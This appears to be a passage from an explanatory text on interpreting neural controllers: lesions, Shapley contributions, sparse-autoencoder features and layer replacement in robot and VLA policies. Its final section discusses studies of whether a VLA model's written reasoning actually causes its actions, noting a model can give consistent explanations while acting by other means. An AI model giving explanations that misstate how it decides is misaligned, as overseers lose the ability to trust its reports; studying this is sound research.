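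They began with 30 sine waves feeding one artificial neuron. The waves combined five amplitudes with six frequencies. The neuron handled them in three ways:

- When it simply added the waves, each wave's contribution was identical to the wave itself.
- When it added them and doubled the total, each contribution was twice the wave, so activity and contribution still had a correlation of 1.
- When it passed the total through tanh, a function that squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, the contributions became distorted copies of the waves.

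Two inputs are enough to show where the distortion comes from. Let the output be tanh(a + b), and keep a at 1 while b changes:

| b | Effect of restoring a first | Effect of restoring a second | Contribution of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.004 | 0.38 |

The activity of a is the same in every row, but its contribution falls by more than half as b pushes the neuron towards its flat region. Activity and contribution can even move in opposite directions. If a rises from 1 to 1.2 while b rises from 0 to 3, a's contribution falls from 0.76 to 0.42.

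The sign is more reliable in this example because tanh always increases with its input, so a positive input can only have a positive contribution. Fakhar and colleagues therefore expected activity in a real network to differ from contribution but still be a good guide to it.

### A nearly silent unit with a large contribution

They tested this on an echo state network, a recurrent network with fixed, random internal connections. Training adjusts only the readout, the weights that combine the units' activities into the output. The network had 36 units and learned to continue a chaotic time series. During training, the units received the correct series through the feedback connections from the output. Afterwards, they received the network's own output instead, which formed a simple closed loop, although the network didn't control a body.

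To lesion a unit, they set all its incoming and outgoing weights to zero. The contributions differed greatly from the recorded activity:

- Unit 32 was almost silent, with activity between −0.0003 and 0.007, but it made a large contribution to the output.
- The correlation between a unit's activity and its contribution was positive for some units, negative for others and near zero for others. The team plotted one example of each kind, and the three units had very similar activity.
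- The unit with the largest readout weight varied little in activity but a lot in contribution. The unit with the smallest weight showed the opposite pattern. This held when they repeated the analysis with 50 random seeds.

A second network, with 100 units, produced a sine wave at whatever frequency its input specified. Activity and contribution differed there too.

The three similar units show that the toy network's problem also occurs in a trained network. Their contributions correlated with their activity in opposite ways or not at all, so neither the slope method nor any other rule based only on activity and output could describe all three correctly. A longer recording or a better correlation measure would help only if it revealed differences in their activity.

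Ignoring units that barely vary, as analysts often do, is also risky because it would remove unit 32. The slope method would keep unit 32 but would not show that it is important.

### What the readout explains

The equations can account for part of this disagreement without any lesions. The first network's output is a weighted sum of its units' activities, so at any step a unit's direct contribution is

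readout weight × activity

These direct contributions account for the part of the output that comes from the units. The correlation between a unit's activity and its direct contribution is exactly 1 or −1, with the same sign as the unit's weight. An analyst who knows the weights can therefore predict many of the signs and see when a nearly silent unit has a large weight.

A correlation near zero needs another explanation. Removing a unit also changes the activity of the others, and the Shapley calculation includes those changes, but the direct contribution doesn't. Fakhar and colleagues likewise attribute the remaining difference to interactions between units. Activity and contribution should therefore agree best when a unit affects the output mainly through a direct connection of known sign and removing it changes the other units little.

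In the parking rover, the command neurons AVA and AVB come closest to meeting this condition. Even for AVA, though, the currents in the right-turn neuron would be a better guide than co-movement. The slope labels are least trustworthy for the neurons that act only through AVA and AVB.

Shapley values always add up to the output, so checking their sum can find an error in the code. The team takes the matching sum as a sign that the method divided the output correctly, but the direct contributions also add up to the output and give different answers. The check therefore can't show which division is more faithful.

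### Retraining and timing

The team retrained the readout after each lesion to keep the network stable, which changes what a unit's contribution means. If units A and B carry the same signal and the output uses only A, removing A alone does no harm because the retrained readout uses B instead. B therefore gets credit for a signal that the original network never read from it. The team also ran a version without retraining and reports that retraining didn't affect the pattern. An analyst who wants to explain the original policy should still keep its weights fixed.

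Comparing traces step by step creates another difficulty. Suppose the intact output is sin(t) and removing a unit only delays it by a quarter of a cycle. The difference is

sin(t) − sin(t − 90°) = 1.41 sin(t + 45°)

The unit seems to contribute a wave 41% larger than the whole output, although removing it changed only the timing. This error is especially likely with a chaotic series, because small differences between two runs grow until their values at the same step are almost unrelated.

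The same would happen with a walking robot if a lesion slowed its steps slightly. An analyst could compare the runs at the same position in the gait cycle instead of at the same time, or treat step frequency and step size as separate outcomes. Fakhar and colleagues point out that a unit's contribution to the output differs from its contribution to a measure of performance, and suggest comparing several such measures for the same network.

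### A processor whose workings are known

In most networks, nobody knows the correct attribution in advance. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying the MOS 6502, an early home-computer chip with a design that engineers understand completely. They ran three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, on a simulation of its 3,510 transistors and treated each game as a behaviour. They applied several standard neuroscience methods and concluded that the results didn't meaningfully describe how the chip processes information.

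Their lesion experiment removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started:

| Effect of removing the transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| none | 1,565 |
| all three games fail | 1,560 |
| only one or two games fail | about 385 |

Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but the chip has no parts made for a particular game. Its transistors implement simple operations such as addition, and a game fails if it uses an operation that no longer works. Calling one of them a "Donkey Kong transistor" would therefore be misleading.

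The lesion results are correct, since those transistors are necessary for those games, but it is a mistake to infer what a transistor does from the game that needs it. The same mistake is easy to make with phases. Suppose the rover can't turn right without a particular interneuron. The interneuron might command right turns, or it might compare two headings, a calculation that the straight phases happen not to need. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor repeat one operation so that the effect of a lesion is easier to interpret. For the rover, this would mean testing the same neuron in many short manoeuvres that differ in one respect at a time.

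They also had the complete wiring diagram. An algorithm sorted the transistors into several types by their connections, but the chip has only one physical type of transistor. The diagram was enough to simulate the chip, but it didn't explain the calculation. A small worm-inspired circuit may likewise be hard to understand even when all its connections are known.

The chip is an imperfect stand-in for a trained policy. Nearly half of its transistors were essential to all three games, whereas Meyes and colleagues could often silence large parts of a balancing policy without harm, so single lesions are likely to miss more in a trained network. Jonas and Kording's question is also broader than attribution. A lesion can give a clear answer to an engineer who only needs to know whether the rover can turn right without AVD.

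### Cell types instead of single cells

When no single unit is essential, an analyst can test a group. Biology sometimes suggests which units belong together, because neurons of one type tend to have similar connections. *Neural Circuit Architectural Priors for Rat Locomotion* (Bhattasali, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports both activity and lesion results for such groups in a simulated rat.

The controller's rhythm generator imitates circuits in the spinal cord, where V0 interneurons help the left and right legs alternate and V3 interneurons help them move together. The rat walks or trots at low and medium speeds and bounds at high speed. The team found that V0 activity declined as speed increased and vanished during bounding, while V3 activity rose.

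They then multiplied each group's activity by a factor k while the rat moved at 0.4 metres per second, a speed at which it normally trots. Setting k to zero for V0 replaced the trot with bounding, while setting it to zero for V3 left the trot intact. The lesion results agree with the groups' activity in this case, since V0 is active during the trot and V3 is most active during bounding.

Conditions favoured this agreement because the team designed the circuit to work this way. They built the rhythm generator from published models, with the sign of each connection known, and kept its weights fixed during training. The result still wasn't guaranteed, because training set the connections from the rhythm generator to the body, and the body sends feedback to the circuit. Trotting also remained the most common gait when the team multiplied the rhythm generator's weights by random noise, even at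 the highest noise level. To test V3's role in bounding as well, they would need to lesion it at high speed.

In the partial lesions, the trot persisted as k for V0 fell from 1 to about 0.35, and bounding had replaced it by the time k reached about 0.1, so a slight reduction would not have revealed V0's role. An analyst who lacks the time for many lesions could look for such thresholds by testing a few values of k for each group.

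### From 28 synapses to 101,263 weights

The parking rover's circuit has 28 synapses, while the controller in *Humanoid Locomotion with a Fly-Inspired Recurrent Controller* (Guan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) has 101,263 recurrent weights among 3,609 units. It walks a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid robot and controls 15 of its joints. Labels from a map of the fly's nervous system classify 135 of the units as motor neurons, 2,188 as interneurons and 1,286 as descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the body.

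The preprint, which has not been through peer review, reports that the controller completed 61 of 63 tests across different terrains, speeds and starting directions. The interventions were on whole parts of the controller:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Reset the recurrent state to zero before every command | successes fall from 19 of 21 to 0 of 21, with every run ending within 1.3 seconds |
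| Replace the depth-camera input at 252 recorded moments | no change in the command |
| Set the depth-processing branch's memory to zero at those moments | no change in the command |
| Set the body readings and movement command to zero at those moments | the command changes substantially |

The reset shows that the controller depends on its recurrent state, but not which units hold the information it needs. Setting every unit to zero also removes the recurrent signals between units, so the test can't separate memory from communication. Guan and colleagues describe the result as evidence about the system as a whole. They plot the average activity of groups of units and don't test individual units.

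The depth branch also shows that wiring can be misleading. It connects to the controller on the diagram, but its output was zero throughout the intact runs, which used an artificial depth image filled with zeros. Counting connections would therefore give it a role it didn't have. Unit labels can mislead too. Units labelled as descending neurons can be active while the branch that is supposed to send signals down to the controller is silent, because every unit also receives body readings through a separate set of dense connections.

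Testing individual units by removing each of the 3,609 in each of the 21 conditions would take 75,789 runs of up to 12 seconds, or about ten and a half days of simulated walking, which is feasible if many computers share the runs. Estimating Shapley values from 1,000 random orders in a single condition would take about 3.6 million runs, or 500 days of simulated walking.

The analyst could start with fewer runs by using the fly labels to divide the units into 37 groups. Lesioning each group in each condition would take 777 runs. The analyst could then test single units only in the groups whose lesions had an effect. This two-stage search could miss units in different groups that compensate for each other, but it would provide far more detail than resetting the whole state.

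### Units and features in robot policies that follow instructions

Modern robot policies can be much larger still. A vision-language-action (VLA) model takes camera images and a written instruction, and outputs robot movements. Such models usually start from a network trained on images and text, and some have several billion parameters.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic interpretability for steering vision-language-action models*, held chosen neurons at fixed values. According to *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026), this changed the speed and lift height of robot movements in two VLA models. The result is causal evidence that the neurons can influence movement, but it doesn't show how much they contribute in a normal run, because the neurons may rarely take those values.

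A neuron in a large network often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore replace neurons with features, which are directions in the space of hidden activity. They find them with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rebuild the hidden activity h from a small number of features:

h ≈ sum over features j of (strength of j × direction of j)

Grant and colleagues allowed 64 features to be active at a time, out of a set four or eight times as large as the number of hidden units. The features may not match the parts that the policy uses. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, warn against assuming that features will separate cleanly, since a policy can succeed without forming clean concepts. They choose features by comparing them with behavioural events from recorded runs, a more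 systematic version of labelling a unit by the phase in which it is active. Grant and colleagues report that suppressing such features lowered the success of two policies.

A drop in success is weak evidence by itself that a feature has the role its label suggests, because damage almost anywhere can make a robot fail. A good control is to suppress other features that are equally active but unrelated to the event. A stronger test is whether suppressing the feature disrupts the labelled event but not the other phases.

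### How often a label predicts the effect of a lesion

Grant and colleagues tested five VLA models and a smaller policy that takes no instructions, in more than 420,000 runs. To find features for a concept, such as a type of object or motion, they compared each feature's activity in tasks with and without it:

score = (difference in average activity / standard deviation) × share of samples in which the feature is active

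If a feature averages 3 in tasks with the concept and 1 in the others, with a standard deviation of 2, and is active in 40% of samples, its score is (3 − 1)/2 × 0.4 = 0.4. The score measures association, so it has the same weakness as other labels based on activity.

The team then removed features one at a time, which had no effect in 28% to 92% of the combinations of concept and task. The team suggests that several features represent the same concept, but, as with the balancing policies, the removed features could instead be irrelevant. Removing several of a concept's features together would help distinguish these explanations.

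The models also differed in how much the removals hurt performance. In two of the five, at least 40% of the tested removals cut the success rate by 50 percentage points or more at most of the depths. In the other three, fewer than 10% did so at almost every depth. A result from one robot policy may therefore not hold for another, even when both perform similar tasks.

Sparse autoencoders can also score well on explained variance, the usual measure of their accuracy, while losing information the policy needs. One of the models, π0.5, plans 50 movements at a time. When the team averaged the hidden activity over these movements, the autoencoder still explained more than 95% of the variance, but the robot's success rate fell from 89.9% to 3.3%. The averaging had removed the differences in activity between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task, which the policy uses to identify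 its current phase.

Grant and colleagues also found that a probe could identify the type of instruction from late-layer activity with over 99% accuracy, although in many tasks behaviour changed little with the instruction. When they told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs.

### Replacing a whole layer

Since single features often had little effect, the team also replaced the activity of entire layers. They recorded a policy's activity during one task, then inserted the recording at every step while the same policy ran in a different scene with a different instruction. For π0.5, the actions resembled the recorded task more than the new one 99.6% of the time, excluding close calls. Random activity of the same size produced chance-level agreement.

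They repeated the experiment with a real robot arm:

| Activity inserted | Recorded task: stacking blocks | Recorded task: putting a toy in a bowl |
|---|---|---|
| The recording | 26 of 26 runs | 18 of 26 runs |
| None | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random, same size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

When the team moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres and inserted the recorded activity, the arm went to the object's old position in all 50 runs. Without the recorded activity, the arm went to the new position. Grant and colleagues conclude that the activity represents positions in the workspace rather than a general idea of the task.

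The controls show that the recording caused the movement, but the conclusion about positions is less secure. The team replaced layers 16 and 17 of the 18-layer part of π0.5 that generates movements. If the numbering starts at 0, layer 17 is the last. Replacing all of its activity at every step comes close to replaying the recorded commands, which would send the arm to the old position. In terms of the earlier distinction between replays and reruns, the robot's commands still affect the environment, but they hardly depend on its current state.

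The effect was also weaker in other models and depended on how the team measured it. In GR00T N1.5, the effect was 57.0% when they compared the directions of the actions but 6.7% when they compared the speed and direction of the robot's hand.

A smaller intervention is more informative about how the policy normally turns a goal into movement, because it leaves the later layers free to respond to the scene. In four of the five VLA models, changing the activity at the position of a missing instruction restored the choice of goal, while random changes or changes taken from the wrong task did not. The result still concerns a pattern across many units, so attributing it to single units would require restoring parts of the pattern separately and measuring what each part adds.

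### Mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness

Some VLA models also write out their reasoning before they act. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) studied this in driving and distinguished two kinds of faithfulness. Behavioural faithfulness means that the observations, the written reasoning and the action are consistent. Mechanistic faithfulness means that the reasoning produces the action, so changing the reasoning must change the action correspondingly.

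For example, a driving model might write that the lane ahead is blocked and that it should move over, then steer into the next lane. This passes a behavioural test because the action matches the explanation. To test the mechanism, an experimenter takes a case where the model wrote "keep lane" and replaces those words with "turn right". If the car still keeps its lane, something other than the written explanation produced the action, however plausible the explanation was.

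Foutter and colleagues check five links, such as the link from the scene to its description and the link from the stated manoeuvre to the steering. Each link R is 1 if it is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and the score is their product:

consistency = R₁ × R₂ × R₃ × R₄ × R₅

One inconsistent link makes the score 0. With perfect judges of consistency, a mechanistically faithful model provably always scores 1. A score of 1 doesn't show that a model is faithful, however, because it can generate a consistent explanation while calculating its action in a different way.

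Researchers trained a driving policy to be more consistent. On test scenes from Germany, its explanations passed all five checks 61.4% of the time, compared with 43.4% for a policy trained only to follow the right path. Since the training rewarded consistency, this doesn't show that the explanations had come to cause the actions. In a harder test, the researchers edited hazards into driving scenes. The reasoning and the driving both responded correctly 7.6% of the time for their policy and 4.6% for a leading model. These percentages match 5 scenes out of 66 and 3 out of 65, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

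The distinction also applies to hidden units. Suppose someone claims that AVD raises the rover's right-turn neuron, RGT, by exciting AVA. If all three neurons rise together in right turns, the claim passes a behavioural test, but so would the claim that unit B drives the toy network. A mechanistic test uses two interventions. If the claim is right, the lesion of AVD proposed earlier should lower both AVA and RGT. RGT should then stay unchanged when the lesion is repeated with AVA fixed at its recorded activity and the recorded sensor readings replayed.
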